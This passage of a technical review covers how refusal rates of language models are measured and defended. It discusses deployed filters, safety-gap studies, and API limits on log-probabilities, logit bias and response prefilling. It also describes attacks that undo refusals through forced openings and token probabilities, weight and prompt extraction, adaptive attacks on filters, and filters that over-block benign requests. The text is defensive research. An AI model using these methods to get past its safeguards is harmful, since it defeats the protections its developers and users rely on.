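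Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a filter that could produce such results. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a trained language model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin and that the filter will continue to block some benign uses. However, a request to name a fruit is far from borderline.

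Log-probabilities could not have predicted these refusals. The API returned no tokens, so it had no log-probabilities to return, and the refusals did not come from the model's next-token distribution. An estimator that used only the model's token probabilities would presumably have put r(x) close to zero for a request to name a fruit. As long as filters only add refusals, the model's own refusal probability is a lower bound on the system's, but here that bound was nearly useless.

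Repeated sampling still works, because it counts refusals regardless of their source. Desyatirikov's counts also show that the same combination of sentence and number could be refused on some requests and not others, though one combination was refused every time. But each request carried a different random identifier, so it is unclear whether the filter's results varied for identical text or depended on the identifier.

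On most interfaces for Fable 5.1, when the classifiers flag a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same arrangement for the earlier Fable 5, which handed over certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Opus 4.8 may answer or refuse, so anyone who estimates r(x) for such a system must decide whether to count a handover as a refusal by the first model.

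Some filters also act too late to keep all the text from the user. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that assesses content by reasoning about a policy, sometimes runs asynchronously to keep delays short. A check that runs alongside the response may finish after the user has read part of it.

### Helpful-only models and the safety gap

Unfiltered output still reflects the model's refusal training, so researchers use helpful-only models to find out how much the model knows but refuses to reveal. Sharma and colleagues used one as a standard for harmful detail. They counted an attack on the guarded system as successful if the system's answer scored at least half as much as the helpful-only model's answer to the same question.

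Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the difference for models whose weights anyone can download. The authors work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = accuracy × compliance

and the safety gap as E after the removal of safeguards minus E before it. Compliance is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by another language model. The questions number 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyber attacks. Accuracy comes from a separate multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

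Dombrowski and colleagues used token probabilities to measure the model's accuracy. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as its first token and took the most probable letter as its answer. They could therefore score the model's knowledge even when its most likely response was a refusal.

The study covered Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. Accuracy in biology rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% in the altered ones. The exception among the original models was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied much more often than the rest of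 its family.

The gap therefore widens as models grow. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both ends of the Llama range, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 for the largest. These figures probably understate the growth, because random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test. After a standard correction for guessing, the accuracies of 55% and 85% become 40% and 80%, so knowledge doubles while the raw score rises by about half.

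Other weaknesses make the absolute size of the gap less certain. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model may answer harmless multiple-choice questions correctly and still be unable to give usable help with a dangerous task. One of their methods for removing safeguards also cut the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with larger losses in small models, and E does not account for this loss. Two model families are also too few to establish a general law. The direction is still credible because it depends only on larger models knowing more and refusal training leaving that knowledge in place.

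Refusal training stopped most of the dangerous questions that Dombrowski and colleagues asked openly, but it made a difference of only two percentage points in the results of Sharma and colleagues. There, bug-bounty participants had written their requests to get past safeguards, and the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. The models also differed, but both results fit the view that refusal training handles plain requests well and disguised ones poorly.

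### Why evaluators get access without filters

Tests of only the guarded version of a model measure how well the safeguards work on the test questions but reveal little about what the model could do without them. In the FAR.AI study, the effective dangerous capability of most of the original models stayed below 0.05 at every size, though the underlying knowledge grew with size. A regulator who saw only those scores would have concluded that the larger models were no more dangerous than the smaller ones.

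The same problem affects Fable 5.1. Its classifiers fired consistently on all the cybersecurity capability tests that Anthropic ran, and the system handed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the scores were therefore nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic turned the safeguards off to measure the new model. With them off, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials on a test that asked for working exploits of known, patched flaws in Firefox.

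Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Testing a helpful-only model, which lacks that training, without filters shows the most that someone who stole the weights might gain. Testing the ordinary model without filters shows how much the protection depends on them, and testing the complete system shows what the public can obtain. An evaluator with access to all three can try the same requests on each to check whether the model and the filters fail on the same ones.

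Anthropic now makes the same distinction between two of its products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted users, beginning with the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported at Mythos 5.1's release that only certain US organisations could get it.

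Mythos 5.1 has been through refusal training, so it is not a helpful-only model, and it still declines malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In terms of the earlier example, its users are closer to the 5% than to the 0.1%, and the developer relies on vetting to compensate. This helps security researchers whose legitimate work the public filter would block. But it also makes a stolen or misused account more useful to an attacker than before, because the filter that would have stopped them is no longer there.

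### Whether a trained copy inherits refusals

Another way to get a model without the original safeguards is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. Some developers limit their APIs partly to hinder this. The student learns by next-token prediction from the teacher's text, so it can pick up refusals only if that text contains some, and a collection of answers to mathematics problems will contain very few.

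The student is even less likely to acquire a filter. When Fable 5.1 returns an empty text, the student has no refusal to imitate, and when Opus 4.8 answers instead, the student learns from a different model's response. The student's developer would have to build a new filter or write refusals for the blocked requests.

The empirical evidence on whether student models inherit refusals from their teachers is indirect. Lu and colleagues showed that models can learn to refuse from a training set containing only about 5% refusals, but they did not compare the trained models with a teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused some requests, but it may have learned to do so from R1's outputs or before distillation.

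There are also signs that a student model doesn't fully inherit its teacher's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter student of R1 to write their dangerous questions, and over 1,100 of them passed screening. This is weak evidence, because writing such a question is much less serious than answering it. They also cite earlier work in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's existing refusals. A student that starts with refusal training could therefore lose some of it by learning from a teacher's harmless answers.

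A proper test would involve training two copies of one base model on the same teacher's outputs, one with the refusals included and one with them removed, and then giving the teacher and both copies the same harmful requests. None of these studies did this. A developer who distils a model therefore has little basis for assuming that the student refuses as often as the teacher, and would need to measure the student's refusal rates.

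## Restricting what the API returns

A developer can also change what its API returns or accepts without changing the model. OpenAI and Google did this in 2024, but they were responding to a way of stealing model weights, not to the loss of refusals. A restriction that protects weights well may do little to prevent the removal of refusals.

### How probabilities leaked part of a model

In the last step of its computation, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers, its hidden state, by a fixed matrix of weights W. The result is one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

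z = W × g(x)

where g(x) is the hidden state for request x. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary: a model might have h = 4,096 and v = 100,000. All the lists of logits that the model can produce therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions, much as the points on a sheet of paper lie in two dimensions however the sheet hangs in a room. Someone who collects complete lists for many requests will find that, after h of them, every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. That point reveals h, the width of the model, and the lists also give W up to an unknown linear transformation.

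Carlini and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's models through an API that offered both log-probabilities and a logit bias. For under $20 they recovered W for two older models, ada and babbage, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract exact weights from a deployed language model, but one layer alone is of little use to someone trying to steal a model, and they saw no immediate practical consequences.

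Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped customers in 2023 from combining log-probabilities with a setting called echo. With that combination, the API had returned log-probabilities for the user's text as well as the model's. An evaluator could have used them to calculate the probability of a specified answer directly, as in the earlier five-token example.

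Some of the proposed defences against theft would not protect refusals. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding random extra dimensions to W so that the model looks wider than it is. Finlayson and colleagues point to architectures without the bottleneck between hidden state and vocabulary, which would stop their method completely. With either defence, the API could still return the probabilities of the tokens that open a refusal. Limits that make theft too expensive may also fail to protect refusals, because a thief needs thousands of complete lists of token probabilities, whereas a user who wants to undo a refusal needs only the probabilities of the few tokens that determine it.

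Log-probabilities can also expose text that a developer wants to keep private, such as system instructions. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a model to reconstruct a hidden request from the log-probabilities of the response. On held-out examples for Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of requests word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. The model needed thousands of log-probabilities at each step, far more than a top-k list contains, so the result is a stronger reason to withhold the full set than to withhold a short list.

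### What providers return in late 2026

In late 2026, *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's older chat interface, still lists all the relevant settings. A customer can request the log-probability of each token in the response and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The page also lists a logit bias from −100 to 100. However, OpenAI warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The page's example uses GPT-6.2 Astra, and the log-probability field in the sample response is empty, but the sample request did not ask for log-probabilities, so the example does not show whether the model supports them.

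Customers have tried to work out for themselves which models return log-probabilities and which accept a temperature setting. On OpenAI's forum, a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that no reasoning model since o1-preview had returned log-probabilities, and that the chat version of GPT-5, which does not reason, did not return them either. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user inferred that GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did not, and complained that no official document made this clear. These reports are unconfirmed and concern older models, so they are mainly useful for deciding what to test. If a model does reject a temperature setting, an evaluator cannot choose the temperature, which is one of the conditions under which r(x) is defined.

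Where OpenAI returns log-probabilities, they cover only the visible message, not the reasoning before it. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning effort set to "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. On a model that always reasons, the log-probabilities may begin after the reasoning has largely determined whether the model will refuse.

There is less evidence about other providers. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini returned at most five alternatives per token, and they cite DeepSeek as another developer that offered top-k log-probabilities. What Google and DeepSeek return may have changed by late 2026, and these findings don't cover Anthropic, xAI or Mistral. Two models from the same company can also differ, so an evaluator has to check the exact version.

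### Returning no log-probabilities, or only the likeliest

An API that returns only text hides the alternatives to each sampled token. Users can still estimate probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs across repeated requests, but rare outcomes require far more requests.

This restriction also affects customers who have no interest in removing refusals. For example, a program that sorts letters into categories can pass a letter to a human whenever the probability of the chosen category falls below 0.9. In the forum thread about GPT-5, a user asks for another way to score confidence. Researchers also lose measurements that take little compute, such as the knowledge test that Dombrowski and colleagues used.

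Returning the probabilities of only the k most likely tokens is a compromise, but even a short list gives the user an upper limit for every other token. Suppose an API returns five tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.015, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.002. They add up to 0.996, so the remaining tokens share 0.004. None of them can have a probability above 0.002, because it would then have been on the list.

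Wang and colleagues measured how much truncation weakens an attack. The table gives their Harmful Info Score for Llama 3 8B at different levels of access.

| Access | Harmful Info Score |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, no attack | 0.39 |
| Top five log-probabilities | 2.21 |
| All log-probabilities | 3.05 |
| All log-probabilities and the weights of the output layer | 3.44 |

With only the top five log-probabilities, the score rose 1.82 points above that of the plain requests, which is 68% of the 2.66-point gain with all of them. Truncation probably reduced the harm somewhat, because the 0.84-point difference is larger than the variation across random seeds in Wang and colleagues' scores for the same model, though they say the loss is not significant.

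Restricting the API reduced harm much more on a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against harmful outputs than on the ordinary version. The more heavily trained model's harm score was 2.35 when the attack used all the log-probabilities and the output layer, 0.75 through a restricted API, and 0.41 for plain requests. The restrictions therefore removed 82% of the attack's gain over plain requests, compared with only 40% on the ordinary model. API restrictions may work best on models that are already harder to attack, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

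### Why truncation hurts some auditors more than attackers

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, built a safety diagnostic that needs log-probabilities. At each position in a response, it compares the scores of a fixed set of refusal-associated tokens with those of a compliance-associated set. Given one successful attack and one failed one, the average difference over just the first five tokens ranked them correctly about 77% of the time.

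To find out whether the diagnostic would work through a commercial API, Park and colleagues took the complete logits of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only the k highest at each position. They did this for 60 harmful requests under each of three kinds of attack. The table gives the range across the three kinds of attack.

| Tokens kept | Refusal tokens that remained | Correlation with the full diagnostic |
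|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.7% to 1.5% | −0.20 to 0.12 |
| Top 20 | 2.0% to 3.2% | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Top 200 | 6.5% to 10.9% | 0.04 to 0.47 |

With 20 tokens, the maximum listed on OpenAI's reference page, the diagnostic did barely better than chance. It agreed with the full version only 52% to 58% of the time on whether refusal or compliance was ahead.

Five tokens were enough to extract harmful answers, but 20 were too few to run a safety check, because the two methods require different parts of the distribution. Extraction requires plausible next tokens, which are by definition at the top of the list. The diagnostic requires the scores of particular tokens wherever they rank. On Llama 3.1 8B, its refusal set contains 51 tokens out of a vocabulary of 128,000, and most of them are unlikely at any given position. The diagnostic scores each set by averaging its ten highest-scoring members,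 but a top-20 list contained only one or two of the refusal tokens.

Short lists may still be useful for some audits. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so an auditor who only wants to know how likely a response is to start with them may find them among the top 20. Park and colleagues note that their diagnostic could also run on log-probabilities for a chosen set of tokens. An API that returned those to an auditor would reveal about a hundred values per position, but it would need some control over who chooses the tokens.

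### Rounding and noise

A developer can make the log-probabilities it returns less exact by rounding them, but this hides only small differences. A tenfold increase in probability raises the log-probability by about 2.3. If the values were rounded to whole numbers, this rise would appear as 2 or 3, and a user testing a change of wording would still know that it had helped.

Random noise has to be large to hide a difference of that size, and a user can average it away by repeating the request. If the API adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each log-probability, the noise in the mean over 100 identical requests has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2. The developer could prevent this by adding the same noise each time a request is repeated, but the user could still get new noise by changing the request slightly.

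Such noise would make honest evaluators' work harder. A true probability of 0.001 would often appear as anything from 0.0001 to 0.007. Converting the log-probabilities back to probabilities also makes upward errors larger than downward ones, so the average of many reported probabilities is too high. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, it is too high by a factor of e^(σ²/2), or about 7.4 when σ = 2. Evaluators would greatly overstate the model's failure probability unless they knew the size of the noise and corrected for it.

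Carlini and colleagues expect that adding enough noise to the logits would stop their extraction method but could make the model less useful. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API could already return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. They suggest that copies of the model on different hardware may explain this. They estimate that four such variants would raise the number of requests needed for one complete list of probabilities about fivefold, from 25,000 to 133,000. They still collected nearly 6,000 lists.

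### Removing or isolating logit bias

Finlayson and colleagues argue that, in theory, hiding log-probabilities is not enough if users can add a logit bias. A large enough bias changes which token the model selects, and the amount needed depends on the gap between the tokens' logits. With enough requests, users can therefore recover the hidden log-probabilities from the text alone.

Whether anyone would do this depends on how many requests it takes. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that one complete list takes 25,000 requests if the API returns the top five log-probabilities and 800,000 if it returns none. They thought OpenAI appeared to be relying on this inefficiency after the 2024 disclosure. But once someone has collected enough lists to describe the h-dimensional space, each further list requires measuring only about h tokens instead of v. With h = 4,096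 and v = 100,000, that reduces the 800,000 requests by a factor of about 24, to about 33,000. Collecting the initial lists takes many more requests, but it only has to be done once for each model, and whoever does it can publish the result.

A milder restriction keeps logit bias but stops it from affecting the reported log-probabilities. This removes the cheapest way to reveal hidden tokens, but the slower method still works because the bias still affects which token is chosen. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's API offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, and that these were enough to work out the log-probability of any chosen token. Carlini and colleagues propose a related rule that forbids using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. They say their extraction is ten times cheaper with both.

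Removing logit bias altogether would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovered complete lists without it, though Carlini and colleagues caution that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could also leak information. Some customers would lose a tool they use to block unwanted words, keep output within a fixed set of answers or imitate the effect of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list, which would let customers forbid tokens but not adjust their scores. This would stop the theft of weights, but it would protect refusals less well than full removal because users would keep some control over what the model writes.

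### Barring users from writing the start of a response

An API can prevent users from writing the start of a response, which restricts their control rather than the information they receive. This may protect refusals better than hiding token probabilities, because Qi and colleagues undid many refusals by controlling only the opening. The method that Wang and colleagues tested on Gemini would not work in the same form without such control. The protection is incomplete if the API accepts large logit biases, since these also influence how a response begins.

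Ordinary customers write the start of a response mainly to fix its format, for instance by supplying the opening bracket of a data file. OpenAI's Structured Outputs setting, which makes the response match a schema the customer provides, can replace much of this use. Safety researchers have no similar substitute when they write the opening to test whether a model's refusals are shallow, or to calculate the probability of a specified answer if the echo option is unavailable.

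### Limiting and monitoring requests

Every indirect method of recovering probabilities takes many requests, so a provider can try to limit how many a user can make. Carlini and colleagues consider capping how often a user may apply a logit bias to the same text. To enforce the cap, the provider would have to record each user's requests and pool these records across accounts, because one person can open several. Carlini and colleagues consider this a significant privacy risk. They also discuss software that looks for suspicious patterns, but warn that attackers have often got past earlier systems of this kind.

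A cap is even harder to target at people who want to undo refusals. If a provider allows 1,000 samples of any one request, an honest evaluator measuring a failure probability of 0.001 may see no failures, while a user who rewords the request each time may never reach the cap. A simple counter is more likely to flag the evaluator, because accurate measurement requires repeating the exact request.

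OpenAI's API has a field where application developers can put a stable identifier for each end user. OpenAI says this helps to detect people who may be breaking its usage policies. The field is useful when one service sends requests on behalf of thousands of people, provided that the service fills it in honestly. OpenAI's newer models also reject the setting that asks for several responses to one request, so anyone who estimates r(x) by counting must send a separate request for each sample, which uses up a rate limit faster.

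### Restrictions against distillation

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that APIs may return only part of the distribution to hinder distillation, since complete probabilities are useful for training a student model. However, ordinary text is often enough to train one. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of altering a teacher's text so that a student would learn less from it. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and each student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 responses.

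Jiang tested every student on mathematics, programming and conversation, and compared its scores with those of a student trained on unaltered responses. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the score was between 93% and 103% of that baseline. Paraphrasing the responses had no consistent effect. Replacing 30% of them with deliberately wrong answers lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but barely changed the mathematics and programming scores.

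Only one defence made a large difference. When Jiang removed the teacher's working and left just the final answer, the student's score in mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. But this also worsened the answers that ordinary customers would have received, and the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%.

The other defences may look weaker than they are. The student was already a capable model from the same family, and the 26 ratios do not measure how much it gained from distillation. If it gained little, even a perfect defence would have left its scores about the same. Jiang also tested only text, so the results do not show how much log-probabilities would have added, but they do show that developers should not expect withholding log-probabilities to prevent distillation.

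### Who should see the probabilities

The strongest argument for exposing token probabilities is that it allows independent auditing. Finlayson and colleagues think providers should regard the leak they found as a useful feature, because it lets customers check which model they are using. If the h-dimensional space stays the same but the logits for a fixed request change, the provider has probably altered its hidden instructions or retrained part of the model. If the space itself changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. In tests on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the method could distinguish consecutive training checkpoints.

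This matters for refusals because a measured r(x) applies only to the version of the system that produced it. An evaluator who doesn't notice an update may publish a figure for a model that no longer exists. OpenAI's reference page still describes a fingerprint that helps customers notice changes to the system, but marks it as deprecated.

A developer could remove log-probabilities from the public API and provide them only to vetted users, much as Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.1. Outside evaluators would then receive log-probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, but most people who want to undo refusals would not. Vetted auditors could also receive the complete lists of log-probabilities that Park and colleagues' diagnostic needs, which a public top-20 setting does not provide.

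Small developers who want confidence scores are unlikely to pass vetting, and a student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. The provider would also decide who may audit it. It could serve a different version of the model to the accounts it has approved, so a check for unannounced changes is most convincing when the provider doesn't know who is checking. An auditor with privileged access would therefore still need to send some of the same requests through an ordinary account and compare the refusal rates. Since the ordinary account returns only text, this comparison can detect a large difference in refusal rates but could easily miss one between two small failure probabilities.

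## Defences in the model and in the choice of tokens

Restricting an API does not change the model's probabilities. A developer can also train the model so that a harmful opening no longer leads to a harmful answer, or change the program that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Most of these defences build on Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend largely on the first few tokens of a response.

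### Training a model to turn back

In ordinary refusal training, every example response refuses from its first word. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then turn back to a refusal. Call the request x, the first k tokens of the harmful answer h₁ to hₖ, and the refusal s. Training on such an example minimises

−ln P(s | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

With k = 0, this is ordinary refusal training. With a larger k, the model learns to refuse where it would otherwise have continued. The loss counts only the refusal tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part.

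A model that only sometimes switches to a refusal partway through a harmful answer can still prevent most long answers from being completed. Suppose a user has forced a harmful opening and the model has a 10% chance of switching to a refusal after each sentence. It then completes a 20-sentence answer only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time, while a model with shallow refusals would nearly always complete it. The user can try again, but would need about eight attempts on average to get a complete answer.

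Qi and colleagues found that after this training, the model differed from its base version further into harmful text. It also held up better when users wrote the opening of its reply, optimised the wording of the request, or sampled repeatedly at varied settings. They claim only that the training often helps against some common methods, and the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

The same training could also teach a model to stop partway through harmless answers, so developers have to balance it with ordinary examples. Refusal training can easily make models refuse too much, as it did with Lu and colleagues' small models.

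Recent open models rarely start to comply with a request and then refuse it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,512 refusals from seven open models, including versions of Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4. The model began as if to comply and declined later in only 31 of them. Nobody forced a harmful opening on these models, so the count does not show that they cannot refuse after one. It is consistent, though, with Qi and colleagues' explanation of why reinforcement learning leaves refusals shallow.

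The newer training methods of *SAVeR²* and *ShallowDefend* also protect more than the opening of a response, but they make responses longer because the model has to reason about the request first. A classifier like Zhang and colleagues' could instead stop an answer midway, but it has to run during generation.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a training method from 2024, act on a model's activations instead of its words. The developer runs harmful answers through the model and trains it until its activations on them no longer point in the same direction as the original model's. A second loss term keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the original's. When the trained model begins a harmful answer, it no longer has the internal states it would need to compute the rest, and its output tends to break down. In principle, this works regardless of how the answer opens or who wrote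 the opening.

In *JULI*, Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary Llama 3 8B and a more heavily trained version with circuit breakers. With access to the top five token probabilities, the Harmful Info Score was 2.21 for the ordinary model and 0.75 for the version with circuit breakers.

That score is low for gibberish, so a low value can mean either a refusal or broken text. The difference matters when estimating r(x), because a strict count would record gibberish as a failure to refuse even though it gave the user nothing useful. A model with circuit breakers could therefore have a high failure probability and still do little harm.

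The training disrupts fewer answers to harmless requests when the second part of the loss covers such requests well. A chemistry lesson shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful chemistry answer, so the training may disrupt chemistry lessons too if the developer's ordinary text contains few of them.

### Refusal-Gated Decoding

Some developers want to sample at high temperatures for more varied responses, but this also makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. On requests that Qwen2.5-7B would normally refuse, Howard and colleagues found that 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal.

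Their method relies on greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely token. It works as follows.

1. The program processes the request once and stores the result for reuse.
2. It generates a few tokens greedily. After each one, it checks the text against a list of refusal openings. A lone "I" passes, because it could still become "I cannot".
3. If the text stops matching the list, the program discards it and samples a response to the original request at the high temperature.
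4. If the text still matches when the response ends or reaches 128 tokens, the program returns this greedy refusal.

For each model, Howard and colleagues listed common refusals and added openings they found in that model's own refusals. They kept an added opening only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it were refusals.

The discarded text has no influence on the sampled response. If r(x) is the refusal probability under ordinary sampling, the new one is therefore roughly

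r′(x) = 1 if the greedy response begins with a listed refusal, and r(x) otherwise

When the model would refuse a harmful request under greedy decoding, the method prevents random sampling from producing an answer instead, but it adds no protection if greedy decoding already produces an answer.

The gain looks large by the measure that Howard and colleagues chose, the share of greedy refusals kept. At temperature 2, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% on average across the seven models and three sets of requests, and the gated method kept 98.3%. The gain is smaller as a share of all harmful requests. The table gives results at temperature 2 on WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests answered.

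| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Refusal-Gated Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.18%, 94.81% | 75.60%, 94.00% | 75.60%, 93.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.92%, 92.96% | 73.70%, 94.20% | 75.65%, 91.94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.68%, 84.67% | 88.30%, 91.90% | 89.17%, 84.03% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered 2.42 points, which brought it level with greedy decoding. The larger gain on Qwen3.8-27B partly reflects incoherent text, which made up as much as 7% of that model's ordinary samples and counted as a failure in both columns. The method consistently improved on ordinary sampling, keeping more greedy refusals in 207 of 210 comparisons across models, datasets and random seeds. Despite the collection's name, Howard and colleagues used only its plain requests, so these figures don't measure resistance to disguised ones.

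The method helps more against users who try repeatedly. When the models refused a request under greedy decoding, ten ordinary samples still included at least one coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of such requests, depending on the model. With the gate, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

The risk also varies between requests. At temperature 2, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples on harmful requests that it refuses under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. If every request had the same risk, ten samples would produce at least one non-refusal for 1 − 0.938¹⁰ = 47% of requests. The measured share was 25%, on a slightly larger set that also included some harmless requests. The failures are therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, and the average understates the risk for those.

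Most of the remaining misses come from unusual wording. Qwen2.5-7B often deflects a request without using any listed opening, and the program passed 20% of the model's greedy refusals to ordinary sampling, which produced non-refusals for about a fifth of them. To catch more of them, Howard and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations at the last token of the request. The classifier predicts whether the greedy response will be a refusal, and the program skips the check when the classifier is confident. This variant kept about as many refusals and cut the delay on answered requests from 2.2–4.3% to at most 0.5%.

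The defence lowered the share of harmless requests answered by between 0.24 and 8.10 points because the model sometimes refuses such requests by mistake. If it refuses one under greedy decoding, the user now gets that refusal every time, whereas sampling would sometimes have produced an answer.

A stronger intervention makes the model refuse far more harmless requests. SafeDecoding, an earlier method, uses a second, safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens. With SafeDecoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests but answered only 70.9% of the harmless ones. It answered 33.9% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, a smaller benchmark.

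### LADE

The list of refusal openings uses only the most likely token at each step. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses less likely tokens. Its method, LADE, uses the probabilities of the response's first token to decide whether to block a request before the model generates anything.

To set it up, they gave Llama 3 8B a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. For each token v, they computed its average probability as a first token over the harmful set, μₕ(v), and over the harmless set, μ_b(v). They ranked the tokens by the gap

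Δ(v) = |μₕ(v) − μ_b(v)|

and kept the top 500. Many of these are not refusal words at all. To use the list on another model, the program finds the nearest equivalent of each token in that model's vocabulary.

For a new request, LADE takes the probabilities of the 500 tokens, scales them to add up to 1, and measures how far this list is from the lists for known harmful requests. It averages the distances to the five nearest lists and blocks the request if the average is below a threshold. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that about 90% of the known harmful requests would fall below it.

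LADE was tested on 304 requests per model from five published attack methods. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 183 of them without LADE and 11 with it. On Gemma 7B, the number fell only from 237 to 79, and one of the five methods was almost unaffected. Adding a safety reminder to each request worked better on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. It stopped every attack, while 12 and 29 respectively got past LADE, but it also made both models refuse more harmless requests.

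LADE blocks harmless requests at very different rates on different models. With Llama 3 8B, it blocked none of 750 harmless security requests and 3.9% of 1,000 health questions. With Mistral 7B, it blocked 10.1% of the security requests, 12.8% of the health questions and 28 of 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

The method depends on refusal training. It classified 94% of requests correctly on average on Gemma 7B, but only 68% on the base version.

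To imitate a commercial API, Lee and colleagues hid all but the most likely first tokens from LADE. They ran this test on three models with 6,999 requests in total.

| First tokens visible | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.60% | 2.51% |
| 20 | 93.92% | 2.31% |
| All | 93.92% | 2.33% |

With 20 tokens, LADE made the same decision as with the full list on all but one request. Park and colleagues' diagnostic barely beat chance with the same number. LADE probably does better because it uses the tokens whose probabilities change most, and these often rank near the top.

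A company that builds a product on someone else's model could therefore run LADE itself if the API returns five log-probabilities for the first token. If the provider withdrew these log-probabilities, users would lose a tool for undoing refusals, but the company would also lose a way to block harmful requests.

An attacker who has the weights and knows every part of the LADE filter can often get past it. In a test with 50 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B, such an attack cut the share that LADE recognised from 100% to 48%. The same kind of attack cut the share recognised by WildGuard, a separate classifier, from 99.7% to 22%. Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE holds up better because the attacker has to change the model's first-token probabilities and still get a harmful answer from that model, while a separate classifier can be fooled on its own. With 50 requests the standard error is about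 7 points, so LADE's advantage over WildGuard is probably real. Some of the requests that passed the filters may not have drawn a harmful answer.

A provider can also add requests that got past the filter to the list of known harmful ones. With one attack method, LADE then caught 93.5% of new requests, up from 42%, but it also blocked 5.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack against the improved filter, the share it caught fell to 48%. The original filter caught only 24% against this stronger version of the attack.

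### Stopping a response early

Park and colleagues follow the response for longer. They write S_t for the lead of complying tokens over refusing ones in their diagnostic at position t, and record the first position at which refusal takes the lead:

t_cross = the smallest t ≥ 1 for which S_t < 0

The crossing usually happens within a few tokens when an attack fails, and late or never when it succeeds. Park and colleagues used this crossing time to derive a rule that halts generation, with a window of five tokens. They tested it on four open models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. The rule cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped none of the plain harmless requests.

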